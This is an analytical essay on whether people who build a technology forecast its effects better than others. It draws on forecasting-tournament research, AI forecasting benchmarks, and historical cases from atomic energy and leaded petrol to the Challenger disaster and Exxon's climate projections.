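On every test of ability, people with higher scores tend to forecast more accurately, so the argument from general ability has some support. But a forecaster's past accuracy predicts later accuracy roughly twice as well as any of the tests. Atanasov and Himmelstein found the same pattern in 89 correlations collected from 16 manuscripts. Measures that did not use past accuracy had a typical correlation of 0.20 with forecasting accuracy. In one study of 515 Good Judgment Project forecasters, accuracy on one random half of the questions correlated with accuracy on the other half at 0.75.

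Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu found that once 20 questions had resolved, what people had done in the tournament predicted their later accuracy better than everything the researchers had learned about them beforehand. Before that point, the tests were useful. When the researchers averaged the volunteers' forecasts and gave more weight to people with promising test results and habits of thought, the crowd's Brier score improved from 0.271 to 0.239 on the 0-to-2 scale. Adding past accuracy to the weights improved it only slightly further, to 0.236.

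Effort also mattered. In the Good Judgment Project, the number of times people revised their forecasts correlated with accuracy at 0.49, and the time they spent thinking before a forecast at 0.30. Part of the first figure reflects how the tournament worked, since someone who revises a forecast in the last week can use news that did not exist in the first. When Mellers and colleagues scored only each person's first forecast on a question, the advantage of frequent revisers disappeared, while the links with intelligence and knowledge remained. An engineer who tells a newspaper once what AI will do to employment is making a first forecast, and so gets no benefit from a habit of revising. (How people revise matters too. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that those who make large changes tend to be less accurate, so the best pattern seems to be many small steps.)

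The researchers also randomly assigned people to work in teams or alone, and to receive training in probability or not. Working in a team correlated with accuracy at 0.30 and training at 0.17. Because the assignment was random, these figures are evidence that teams and training improve forecasts, whereas a correlation with intelligence could partly reflect another trait of intelligent people, such as greater interest in the news. A company that wants its engineers to forecast better might gain more from putting them in teams and training them than from hiring more intelligent engineers.

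Intelligence also predicted accuracy less well as the tournament went on. The correlation between pattern-puzzle scores and accuracy fell from 0.22 over the first 50 questions to 0.10 over the last 50. Practice may have helped forecasters with lower scores catch up. If so, intelligence should matter most where people have had little practice, which probably includes forecasting the social effects of a new technology. But nobody knows whether it would help as much on a question about 2040.

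### Tests that predict much more

More recent studies have found far stronger links. Merkle, Petrov and colleagues analysed results from 170 people recruited through Facebook in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024). The participants took a long set of tests and forecast 15 quantities. Test performance correlated with accuracy at 0.71. In a second study, with 1,194 people and 36 questions, the correlation was about 0.67. The full set of tests took about 103 minutes, but a 17-minute selection still gave a correlation of 0.61 in the first group.

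One of the most informative tests took two or three minutes and measured denominator neglect, the tendency to judge a proportion by its top number, so that a 9-in-100 chance seems better than a 1-in-10 chance. People who make this mistake will struggle with probabilities. Merkle and colleagues found that most of the tests gave more information about weak performers than strong ones, so an employer could use them more reliably to screen out poor forecasters than to identify excellent ones.

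*The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, from the same research programme, describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the differences in people's forecasting accuracy. Probability skills, such as using base rates (how often something usually happens), predicted accuracy even among people with similar general intelligence. The test includes real forecasting questions, so the 75% partly reflects how well people's accuracy on some forecasts predicts their accuracy on others. A piece of the same title in Telling the Future, by a former Good Judgment Project forecaster, describes an earlier version in which the cognitive tasks alone explained about 40%, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.63, which is still high.

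Two thirds of the superforecasters who took the newer test scored above the 75th percentile, so an employer who hired only from the top quarter would have turned away the other third.

These correlations are probably so much higher than the 0.22 from the Good Judgment Project partly because Merkle and colleagues used more tests, which reduces the effect of luck on any one of them, and partly because their forecasting questions were more like the tests. All the questions asked people to forecast the future value of a quantity that changes over time, and the tests included continuing a series of numbers. Forecasting whether Bashar al-Assad will still be president of Syria in three months depends more on knowledge of Syria. Questions about a technology's capability, such as next year's score on a benchmark, often resemble the extrapolation tasks. Questions about how a government will respond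 to the technology are more like the question about Assad, so 0.22 is probably the better guide for them.

The groups studied also differed. The Good Judgment Project's forecasters averaged 2.10 out of 3 on the reflection test, close to the 2.18 averaged by students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Between 86% and 93% of the forecasters answered each of the three numeracy questions correctly. With so few wrong answers, these questions could not separate good forecasters from bad ones, however much numeracy matters to forecasting.

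### Range restriction

This is an example of range restriction. Height helps in basketball, but it is a much weaker predictor of who plays best among professionals, who are nearly all tall, than among the public. The same should be true of intelligence among people who build difficult technologies, because universities and employers have already rejected most applicants with low scores.

There is a standard formula for the size of the effect:

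$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

Here *r* is the correlation between ability and foresight in the whole population, *r′* is the same correlation within the group, and *u* is the group's standard deviation in ability divided by the population's.

The formula comes from splitting foresight into two parts, with both ability and foresight measured in population standard deviations. One part depends on ability and has a standard deviation of *r*. The other depends on everything else and has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1 − *r*². In a group whose ability varies only *u* times as much as the population's, the standard deviation of the first part shrinks to *ru* and the second part stays the same. The total variance of foresight is then 1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*², and dividing *ru* by its square root gives the correlation within the group. The formula assumes that ability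 is linked to foresight in the same way inside the group as outside it, and that people entered the group because of their ability.

Suppose that ability and foresight correlate at 0.35 among the public, and that the ability of AI builders varies only 40% as much as the public's:

$$r' = \frac{0.35 \times 0.4}{\sqrt{1 - 0.1225 + 0.0196}} = \frac{0.14}{0.947} \approx 0.15$$

Both inputs are illustrative. The 0.35 lies between the tournament results and the newer, higher ones, and the 0.4 is a guess.

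Now suppose, also for illustration, that the average builder is two standard deviations above the public average in ability. The average builder should then be 0.7 standard deviations (0.35 × 2) above the public average in foresight, better than about three quarters of the public. If scores follow a bell curve, 25 randomly chosen builders would have a better average foresight score than 25 randomly chosen members of the public more than 99 times in 100. But in a random pair of builders, the abler one would be the better forecaster only about 55% of the time, compared with about 61% for a random pair from the public.

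Intelligence can therefore correlate only weakly with forecasting accuracy among builders even if builders forecast much better than the public. In this example, though, equally intelligent economists would have the same advantage over the public.

Among the 2018 volunteers, more educated people forecast somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.13. Among the paid workers, the correlation was −0.03. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu think this is probably because only 11% of the paid workers had a degree, so education hardly varied.

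Range restriction can't explain the whole gap. It would shrink a correlation of 0.7 to 0.22 by itself only if *u* were about 0.23. The Good Judgment Project's scores on the pattern puzzles had a standard deviation of 2.43 on a scale from 0 to 12, so an unrestricted group would need a standard deviation of more than 10. The largest possible on that scale is 6. Most of the gap must therefore come from the questions and the tests.

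The formula also covers only the ability that tests measure. Two engineers with the same score can differ greatly in what they have built, and perhaps that difference predicts foresight better. Psychologists have little evidence on this. The closest measure in Atanasov and Himmelstein's collection is the h-index, which measures a researcher's success. A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have been cited at least 20 times each. The h-index had no correlation with accuracy in one study, and in another, researchers with a higher h-index were slightly more accurate, with a correlation of 0.15. Scientific success is not the same as building skill, but it is closer to it than a puzzle test score is, and it predicts accuracy no better than the test score does.

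### Specialists against good forecasters

Tetlock's long study of political experts, published in 2005, measured how accurately people forecast within their own profession. He asked them for the probabilities of events up to five years ahead, such as, in 1988, whether apartheid in South Africa would end without violence and whether a coup would remove Mikhail Gorbachev. The experts often struggled to beat simple statistical rules, and sometimes even chance.

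Atanasov and Himmelstein report correlations from Tetlock's study that are more informative about builders than its overall result. Experts who were well calibrated in their own specialty, meaning that the probabilities they gave closely matched how often the events happened, tended to be well calibrated outside it too (a correlation of 0.39). How relevant they thought their expertise was to a question hardly mattered (a correlation of 0.09). Good judgment was partly a personal trait that carried over from one subject to another.

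Among the political experts Tetlock studied, those more in demand from the media, governments and companies tended to be more overconfident, with a correlation of 0.33. Tetlock couldn't tell from this correlation alone whether fame makes experts overconfident or journalists prefer experts who sound certain. Either way, a reader who hears mostly from famous experts will hear more overconfidence than is typical of the profession. The same could easily be true of AI builders, whom Tetlock didn't study, since newspapers also choose which of them to quote.

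Tetlock also divided experts into hedgehogs, who explain as much as possible with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many small ones. Foxes were better calibrated, with a correlation of 0.35 between thinking style and calibration. In the Good Judgment Project, people answered a single question about which type they resembled, and their answers had a correlation of only 0.09 with accuracy. The distinction may matter less than its popularity suggests, or people may be bad at classifying themselves.

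Admirers of superforecasters often say that superforecasters beat American intelligence analysts by about 30%, even though the analysts could read secret material. The figure comes from a leak to the newspaper columnist David Ignatius. The intelligence agencies have never denied it, but outsiders can't check it because much of the evidence is still classified.

Even if the 30% figure is accurate, it may not measure the difference between generalists and specialists. The analysts forecast in an internal prediction market, while the Good Judgment Project combined its forecasters' probabilities using formulas that gave more weight to the better forecasters. Secret markets have few traders, which makes their prices less reliable, so some of the gap may come from the method of combining forecasts. The analysts could also choose their questions, and outsiders don't know whether they stuck to their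 own subjects, so some of their forecasts may not have been specialist forecasts.

When researchers gave financial professionals and university students the same forecasting tasks, the professionals forecast real markets more accurately, but the two groups did about equally well on the most artificial tasks. The professionals' advantage came from knowing more about finance rather than from cognitive ability. Builders of a technology would need a similar advantage in knowledge to foresee its consequences better than equally intelligent outsiders.

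These results support a modest version of the argument from knowledge. Knowing a subject helps, but specialists still vary a great deal in how well they forecast, and success in the field is a poor predictor of who forecasts well. A panel of people who know the technology should do better if they are chosen for their forecasting records rather than their seniority.

### AI models as forecasters

AI models provide another way to test whether technical ability and foresight are correlated. Researchers can give hundreds of models the same forecasting questions on the same day and compare the results with the models' existing scores in mathematics, programming and other skills.

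The best-known test is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) describes the original design. The institute draws 1,000 questions at random from a much larger bank, collects forecasts from dozens of models, and updates a public leaderboard as the questions resolve. About half the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and the rest come from regularly published data, such as share prices and economic statistics. Because the events have not happened, a model can't have read the answers in its training data. For comparison, members of the public and superforecasters answered a set of questions in 2024.

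The public's median forecast at first ranked second, behind only the superforecasters, but had fallen to 22nd by October 2025 as models overtook it. The best model at that time, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. Leading models were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, they would match the superforecasters around November 2026, with a margin of error from December 2025 to January 2028.

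The forecasting website Metaculus has run a more direct contest between a team of its best human forecasters and a team of the best *bots*, programs that use AI models to forecast. In four successive quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, the humans led by 11, 9, 18 and 20 points. The 9-point lead could have been luck. The margins are too uncertain, and the questions changed too much between quarters, to conclude that the bots were falling further behind. On Metaculus's separate leaderboard for individual models, the best model was about 16 points behind the professionals in May 2026. That is roughly the difference in score between OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, which came out 18 months apart.

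A forecasting bot's relative standing depends on which entrants it is compared with. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a bot that used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished 33rd out of 1,130 entrants, in the top 3%. But most entrants answered only some of the questions. Among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of the questions, the bot also ranked 33rd, below the median.

More capable models generally forecast better. In the first year of Metaculus's bot contests, the choice of model mattered more than anything else a bot's designer did. Simple bots that used a single forecast from a leading model finished in the top five. A later survey of 39 designers found almost no correlation (0.08) between the time spent on a bot and its score, although designers who spent hardly any time tended to lose.

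Range restriction also applies here, because 34 of the 39 designers were using a leading model by autumn 2025, and the choice of model no longer separated most of the entrants. Differences in the surrounding software, such as how a bot searched for news and combined several forecasts, began to show in the results only then. The best of this software improved accuracy about as much as nine months of progress in the models.

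The link with coding ability is much harder to measure. A company's newer models usually write better programs than its older ones, but they also know more recent news, reason better and follow instructions more closely. Recent knowledge alone affects forecasting accuracy. In one test on past events, models' accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by about a fifth over four years as their training data grew older. Coding and forecasting scores would therefore probably correlate strongly even if learning to code did not improve forecasting.

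Specific practice can also make up for a lack of general ability. The AI firm Lightning Rod trained a fairly small model, Foresight-32B, on the outcomes of past forecasting questions. On Metaculus questions it had not been trained on, it scored 0.179 (lower is better), while a model about seven times as large without this training scored 0.211. Similarly, in the human results, accuracy could be predicted a good deal better from training and forecasting record together with intelligence tests than from the tests alone.

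### Have the machines caught up?

In a Forecasting Research Institute survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench superforecasters by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that many of these respondents thought the milestone would mean little. The superforecasters answered their questions once, in 2024, and the models now answer different ones, so the institute has to adjust for differences in difficulty. Many questions are about weather, sport or finance, where a model can process more data than a person. New models also enter every two weeks, so one may eventually beat the human score by luck.

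Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and companies, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. The same interest applies to its report that superforecasters were still almost 50% more accurate than the nearest AI system on questions taken from prediction markets. Its complaints about the benchmark are reasonable, though, and some come from the survey's own report.

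Other researchers have reported AI systems that match superforecasters, but mostly by *backtesting*, or asking a model about events that have already happened while trying to keep the answers from it. This is difficult because a search engine may return an article written after the event, and a model can't reliably ignore what it has learned. One of the more careful attempts, the AIA Forecaster, scored 0.108 against a superforecaster median of 0.111. Its developers also tested it on 64 live questions, but said these were too few to distinguish it from the market's forecasts.

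In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting world events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and use simple software. They argue that such events involve a lot of unavoidable chance, and that good human forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone could know. By contrast, computers far surpassed humans at chess, which involves no luck.

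Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not pull clearly ahead of human forecasters had not failed by May 2026, when the best humans still led in live comparisons. AI companies have released stronger models since then, but the prediction will still be right if an AI system only matches superforecasters. Human forecasters may also keep improving. In an experiment with 991 people, those helped by an AI assistant made forecasts about a quarter more accurate, so a trained team with good software is harder to beat than the superforecasters of 2024.

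Comparing AI with the best human forecasters could also help show how much human forecasts can improve. If machines with far more knowledge and computing power never forecast much better than the best humans, then most of what humans fail to foresee is probably unpredictable, as sceptics about foresight believe. If machines do much better, humans must have been missing usable information, and some builders might be able to learn to use it.

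### From models to people

A correlation between two abilities across AI models is weaker evidence about people than it looks, because developers improve many of a model's abilities at once by using more data, more computing power and better training. Almost any two abilities will therefore rise together from one generation to the next. People's abilities don't develop this way. An engineer who spends twenty years learning to design chips has that much less time to study labour markets, while a model can train on both.

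Models also lack some things that might distort a builder's judgment, such as shares in the product or a career spent on it. In these contests they forecast wars and share prices, and seldom the consequences of something they made. If a model that writes excellent programs also forecasts elections well, then one system can have both skills, but human programmers still may not.

Both people and models have mostly shown forecasting skill on questions with clear answers and short deadlines. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that forecasters avoid ambiguity by choosing narrow milestones. For instance, a Metaculus question on when machines will match human intelligence defines this by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. A correct forecast on that question would be weak evidence of whether AI will replace professional workers. The Forecasting Research Institute's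 *What did forecasters get right and wrong* says that questions from its 2022 tournament on existential risk should start to show by 2030 whether short-range accuracy carries over to forecasts five to eight years ahead.

AI models allow an experiment that nobody could carry out on people. Researchers could take two copies of the same model, train one heavily on programming, give the other an equal amount of unrelated training, and have both forecast the same events. If the copy trained on programming forecast better, the technical training would be the cause, because the copies would have started out identical. The questions would also need to cover how new software will affect its users, since that is the subject on which the authority of human builders is most disputed.

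## What the makers of earlier technologies foresaw

Participants in forecasting tournaments seldom predict the consequences of something they built themselves. But scientists and engineers have often made such predictions in speeches and memos, and for older technologies we can now compare them with what happened.

### Atomic energy

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who hoped for useful energy from the atom was talking moonshine. Twelve years later the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. People often cite the remark as proof that experts can't see where their own field is going. Rutherford was predicting what the technology could do, which is the kind of prediction its builders ought to be best at.

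Rutherford was more careful than his reputation suggests. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, quote him as ruling out atomic energy only "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". He was right on those terms. Physicists in his laboratory had recently split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts (a unit for the energy of single particles), but only about one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus. If each proton carried one million electronvolts, the experimenters put in about six million times as much energy as they got out.

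Other accounts of the speech make Rutherford's forecast look worse, so judging it requires deciding which version he gave. In one account, he adds that people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy on a commercially valuable scale. Britain opened a nuclear power station 23 years later. *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a cable report published in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian two days after the speech, left out the conditions and said that experiments had proved these hopes to be moonshine.

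Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany after Hitler took power, read about the speech in London. By his own later account, he was crossing a street when he realised that a chain reaction would be possible if some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed. Nuclei do not repel neutrons, which have no electric charge, so the two neutrons could break up two more nuclei, which would release four, and so on. Szilard had read a novel by H. G. Wells about a war with atomic bombs, and knew his idea might make such bombs possible. He applied for a patent in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

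Szilard did not know which element could sustain a nuclear chain reaction. One worked example in his patent alternated carbon with beryllium and relied on a double neutron that nobody had observed. He had chosen beryllium because he relied on an incorrect published figure for the mass of helium. The physicists he approached were unenthusiastic, which was reasonable given how little he could show them. Still, he had the principle right, and by the time chemists in Berlin found in December 1938 that uranium nuclei split, he had already thought through what might follow.

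Rutherford knew far more nuclear physics than Szilard, who had not worked in the field before 1933, so their case is evidence against the idea that skill brings foresight. But two people are a small sample. Badash and colleagues collected four decades of remarks about atomic energy, including some by 13 past or future Nobel laureates, and found laureates among both the optimists and the skeptics. Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more distant the goal of using atomic energy seemed. Frédéric Joliot-Curie had predicted explosive chain reactions in his Nobel speech the year before. Ernest Lawrence, who built particle accelerators, called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship". He was right to be hopeful but for the wrong reason, since better aim with an accelerator never produced useful power. The optimists were mostly counting on improvements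 to known processes, and nobody expected a heavy nucleus to break into large pieces.

Physicists who learned of fission saw almost immediately that it might make a bomb possible. They were worse at predicting how it would be used. The letter that Szilard drafted for Albert Einstein to send to President Roosevelt in August 1939 said that a bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port, but might well prove too heavy for an aircraft. Aircraft dropped both of the bombs used in 1945. According to Badash and colleagues, most nuclear physicists in 1939 thought that if anyone built a weapon it would be the next generation, and they said little about how it would affect relations between countries. The three historians conclude that scientists were "no better at futurism than the rest of the population". They did not test the rest of the population's predictions, so this comparison is a judgment,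 but their evidence fits the idea that builders foresee a technology's capabilities better than its social effects.

### Two calculations at Los Alamos

During the Second World War, physicists on the American bomb project considered whether an atomic bomb might set the air on fire. Its heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing enough energy to fuse others nearby, until the whole atmosphere had burned. They were forecasting how the bomb would behave, and they could not safely test the forecast.

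The physicists compared how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast radiation would cool it. The fire would die out if the air always lost energy faster than fusion supplied it. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the physicists assumed that the nuclei reacted about as often as their size allowed. Edward Teller and two colleagues wrote up a version of the calculation in 1946. Even with this assumption, the losses were always larger than the gains, though at the most dangerous temperature they were only about 1.6 times as large. No bomb then under consideration could have heated enough air to that temperature. The three still called for more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

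Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* says that physicists knew before the first bomb test in July 1945 that it could not ignite the planet, and that Enrico Fermi was joking when he took bets on it at the time. As with forecasts of human extinction, survival is poor evidence that their confidence was justified. A 1979 calculation is better evidence. It found that a self-sustaining reaction could not spread through the air. It could spread through the oceans only if they held twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as they do, and starting it would still take a 20-million-megaton bomb.

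Nine years after the first test, the same laboratory badly miscalculated the yield of a hydrogen bomb. The test, called Castle Bravo, took place at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. The predicted yield was 6 to 7 megatons according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, or 5 to 6 according to Brookings. The actual yield was 15 megatons. Of the lithium in the bomb's fuel, 40% was lithium-6, which the designers expected to react, and nearly all the rest was lithium-7, which they expected to contribute almost nothing. But fast neutrons in the explosion broke up the lithium-7 and made tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

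The people who made these two forecasts had much the same kind of expertise, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain the results. They differed in how they handled what they did not know. The physicists studying the atmosphere knew they lacked a figure and used a very pessimistic one. The Castle Bravo forecasters did not realize their model was missing a reaction, so they had no reason to choose a pessimistic figure for it.

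*The Black Hole Case* (2009), which is about legal attempts to stop a particle collider, credits this reading of Castle Bravo to Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg. Their point is most important when builders say that the chance of disaster is tiny, because the calculation behind the figure may itself be wrong:

$$P(\text{disaster}) = P(\text{disaster} \mid \text{sound})\,P(\text{sound}) + P(\text{disaster} \mid \text{flawed})\,P(\text{flawed})$$

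As an illustration, suppose a calculation puts the risk at one in a million, but one in a hundred such calculations contains a serious flaw, and the real risk when there is a flaw is one in a thousand. The total risk is then about 11 in a million, of which 10 come from the possibility of a flaw. A builder may be the only person able to do the original calculation, but anyone who can look up how often such calculations have failed can estimate the chance of a flaw just as well.

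### Petrol, refrigerators and penicillin

Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, made two inventions that did great harm, for different reasons. In 1921 he found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking. When the US surgeon general asked in 1922 about the danger to the public, Midgley wrongly predicted that the average street would probably have too little lead in it for anyone to detect, though he admitted that nobody had done experiments.

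Other people foresaw the harm at the time. In 1924, five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery that was making the lead additive. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned soon afterwards that exhaust fumes would poison people so gradually that leaded petrol would be in use almost everywhere before the public or the government noticed. His prediction was largely correct. Countries did not start to phase out leaded petrol until the 1970s, and the last one stopped selling it for cars in 2021.

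Midgley knew that lead was poisonous, since he had suffered from lead poisoning. He misjudged the effect of small doses on millions of people over decades. That was a question for doctors and physiologists, and his employer stood to profit from a reassuring answer. A lack of medical knowledge does not fully explain the mistake, because Kehoe was a doctor, paid by the lead industry, and his exposure limit for lead also proved to be wrong.

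Midgley's other invention was the first chlorofluorocarbon, or CFC, which he and his colleagues came up with in 1928 while looking for a safer gas for refrigerators. The gases then in use were poisonous or could catch fire, and leaks sometimes killed people. At a meeting of chemists in 1930, Midgley inhaled a lungful of the new gas and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable. He was right about how the gas would behave in a kitchen. The damage CFCs do to the ozone layer came to light only in 1974, through the work of Molina and Rowland, who had no part in making CFCs.

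It is hard to blame Midgley for missing the danger of CFCs. As late as 1973, James Lovelock, who had invented the instrument that detected CFCs all over the world, wrote that their presence in the air was no conceivable hazard. Midgley foresaw less than outsiders did about leaded gasoline, but neither builders nor outsiders could have foreseen the harm from CFCs in 1930. Although a critic might list both as failures of Midgley's foresight, only the lead case is evidence about whether builders are worse judges than other people.

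Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, is the usual example of a maker who gave a good warning. In his Nobel lecture of December 1945, he described a man who treats his own sore throat with too little penicillin to kill the streptococci. The surviving bacteria become resistant, the man infects his wife, and she dies because penicillin no longer works. Fleming was predicting both that people would misuse the drug and that the misuse would harm health.

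Resistance did spread quickly. By 1948, more than half of the staphylococcus infections at one London hospital were resistant to penicillin. The details of Fleming's story were less accurate. Resistance first became a serious problem in hospitals, where doctors chose the doses, and the streptococcus that causes sore throats has still not become resistant to penicillin. Fleming was also extrapolating from bacteria that had already become resistant in the laboratory. And he was a builder only in a loose sense, because Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and their colleagues at Oxford turned penicillin into a usable drug.

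### What engineers believed and what their organisations said

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after its launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission of inquiry, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle. Their answers ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher estimates coming from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. Feynman pointed out that a risk of 1 in 100,000 would mean NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

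The shuttles flew 135 times before NASA retired them in 2011, and two of them were lost with their crews. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of exactly two losses would have been about 24%:

$$\binom{135}{2}(0.01)^2(0.99)^{133} \approx 0.24$$

If the risk of losing a space shuttle had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, as NASA's managers claimed, the chance of losing two in 135 flights would have been less than one in a million. At the engineers' estimate of about 1 in 100, that record was more than 200,000 times as likely. Even the engineers were probably too optimistic about the early flights, since NASA later estimated that the first few had carried a risk of around 1 in 10.

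Many of the managers were engineers themselves, so the gap between the two sets of estimates probably had more to do with people's jobs, and what those jobs rewarded, than with any difference in technical ability between the builders and the people who spoke for them. On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the booster rockets, advised against flying because cold weather might stop the rubber seals from working. A senior manager then told the company's vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company withdrew its objection, although the vice-president's knowledge of rockets had not changed.

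In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared the warming that scientists at the oil company Exxon had projected between 1977 and 2003 with the warming that followed. The scientists had projected an average of about 0.2°C per decade. Between 63% and 83% of their projections were accurate, about as good as those of independent academics and governments. Publicly, however, the company cast doubt on global warming. In 1997 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an oil congress in Beijing that the earth was cooler than it had been twenty years earlier.

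Exxon's scientists predicted global warming accurately, but they were climate specialists working for an oil company rather than builders of its technology, and some of the projections they reported came from outside models. Their accuracy reflects well on climate science, but it doesn't show whether the engineers who designed the refineries would have predicted the warming any better than the public.

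The two cases show that an organisation's public statements are a bad guide to what its technical staff expect. NASA's official figures, for example, did not reflect what the rocket engineers expected. Internal documents are much better evidence, but inquiries and courts tend to release them after something has gone wrong. Engineers have surely also objected to launches that went well, but hardly anyone has published those memos.

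### Why famous cases cannot give a rate

That last problem affects every case so far. Whether people remember a forecast depends a lot on how it turned out, so counting the hits and misses in these stories would not show how often builders are right.

Imagine that builders have made 1,000 forecasts, of which 600 were right and 400 wrong. A confident prediction that failed makes a good story, so say that one wrong forecast in 20 becomes famous but only one right forecast in 200. Later writers will then have 20 famous misses and 3 famous hits to draw on, and will conclude that builders are right 13% of the time. If people preferred stories about prophets and the two rates of fame changed places, there would be 30 famous hits and 2 famous misses, for a success rate of 94%. The builders' true record is 60% both times. In general,

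$$\frac{\text{famous hits}}{\text{famous misses}} = \frac{\text{all hits}}{\text{all misses}} \times \frac{\text{chance that a hit becomes famous}}{\text{chance that a miss becomes famous}}$$

Nobody knows the last fraction, so nobody can work out from famous cases how often builders were right, even by collecting more of them. A writer who pairs each miss with a hit for balance will find a success rate of about half, however well builders actually predict.

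Judgments of foresight also depend on which remarks are chosen, and an honest account of Rutherford's could be either admiring or critical. In 1903 he joked that somebody might find a way to set off all the matter in the world. In 1914 he said that atomic bombs like those in Wells's new novel did not seem at all promising. Around 1930 he took a senior British defence official aside and suggested that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence. In 1936 he told an audience that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities.

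Famous cases also usually lack a comparison group. Judging whether physicists foresaw atomic weapons better than other people requires knowing what other people expected. The novelist H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs two decades before Szilard's patent, but he took the science from a book by the chemist Frederick Soddy, so his example is weak evidence that outsiders foresee more. It would also help to know how many of the other wars and inventions in novels of the time never happened.

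A single case, such as Castle Bravo, can still show how a forecast went wrong, but measuring how often forecasts go wrong requires choosing a set of them without looking at the results.

### Collections of scored forecasts

A few researchers have taken a book or a group of reports, extracted every forecast clear enough to check, and graded them all. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) checks predictions by Americans about new technologies and their effects. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) grades 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely by 2000. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tests whether nine features of a forecast, such as its method, made it more accurate. *Retrospective Analysis of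 Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) looks at forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents, including some about population and the economy. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) grades predictions from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020.

| Collection | Forecasts | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
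| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled, or on the way | Under half |
| Albright | 100 innovations, predicted in 1967 for 2000 | Eight judges on average rated it good or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts | Happened close to the predicted date | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts, ten years or more ahead | Happened close to the predicted date | 35% (37% for technology) |
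| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, for 2020 | Average mark from 0 to 1 | 76% |

The shares range from 14% to 76%, and much of that spread probably comes from the grading. Fye and colleagues, like Mullins, counted a forecast as right only if its date was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. Kott and Perconti asked only whether the technology existed in a tested, working form by 2020. Suppose a 1996 forecast said a weapon would be available in 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would mark the forecast as entirely right. Under the 30% rule it would be wrong, because the weapon appeared before the allowed period of about 2013 to 2027.

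Kott and Perconti made other choices that probably affected their result. They dropped statements too vague to check. They also turned "this may be possible if research goes well" into "this will be available", which is hard on forecasters who hedged. Ten senior army scientists then gave each forecast a mark from 0 to 1, with partial credit for partial success. Kott and Perconti run the US Army's research laboratory, so they had some interest in finding such forecasts useful. However, they describe their method in enough detail for others to challenge it.

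The 81 forecasts came from a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by a policy scholar, a project by army officers and an adventure novel by an intelligence officer. None of these was mainly the work of people who build weapons, so the forecasts' high score is evidence against the view that only builders can foresee capability. The writers could have learned a good deal from engineers, as Wells did from Soddy. In that case engineers' knowledge mattered, but a reader did not need to be an engineer to use it.

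The accuracy of a forecast seems to depend more on its subject than on the forecaster's profession. In Kott and Perconti's collection, forecasts about sensors, communications and other ways of handling information scored 0.87 on average, and forecasts about guns, armour and vehicles scored 0.65. Albright found a wider gap, with about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication correct and under half in every other field. He attributes this to computing power already getting steadily cheaper by 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to extend. This fits Kahneman and Klein's condition of a regular environment. A computer engineer may therefore have a good forecasting record because the field was easier to predict.

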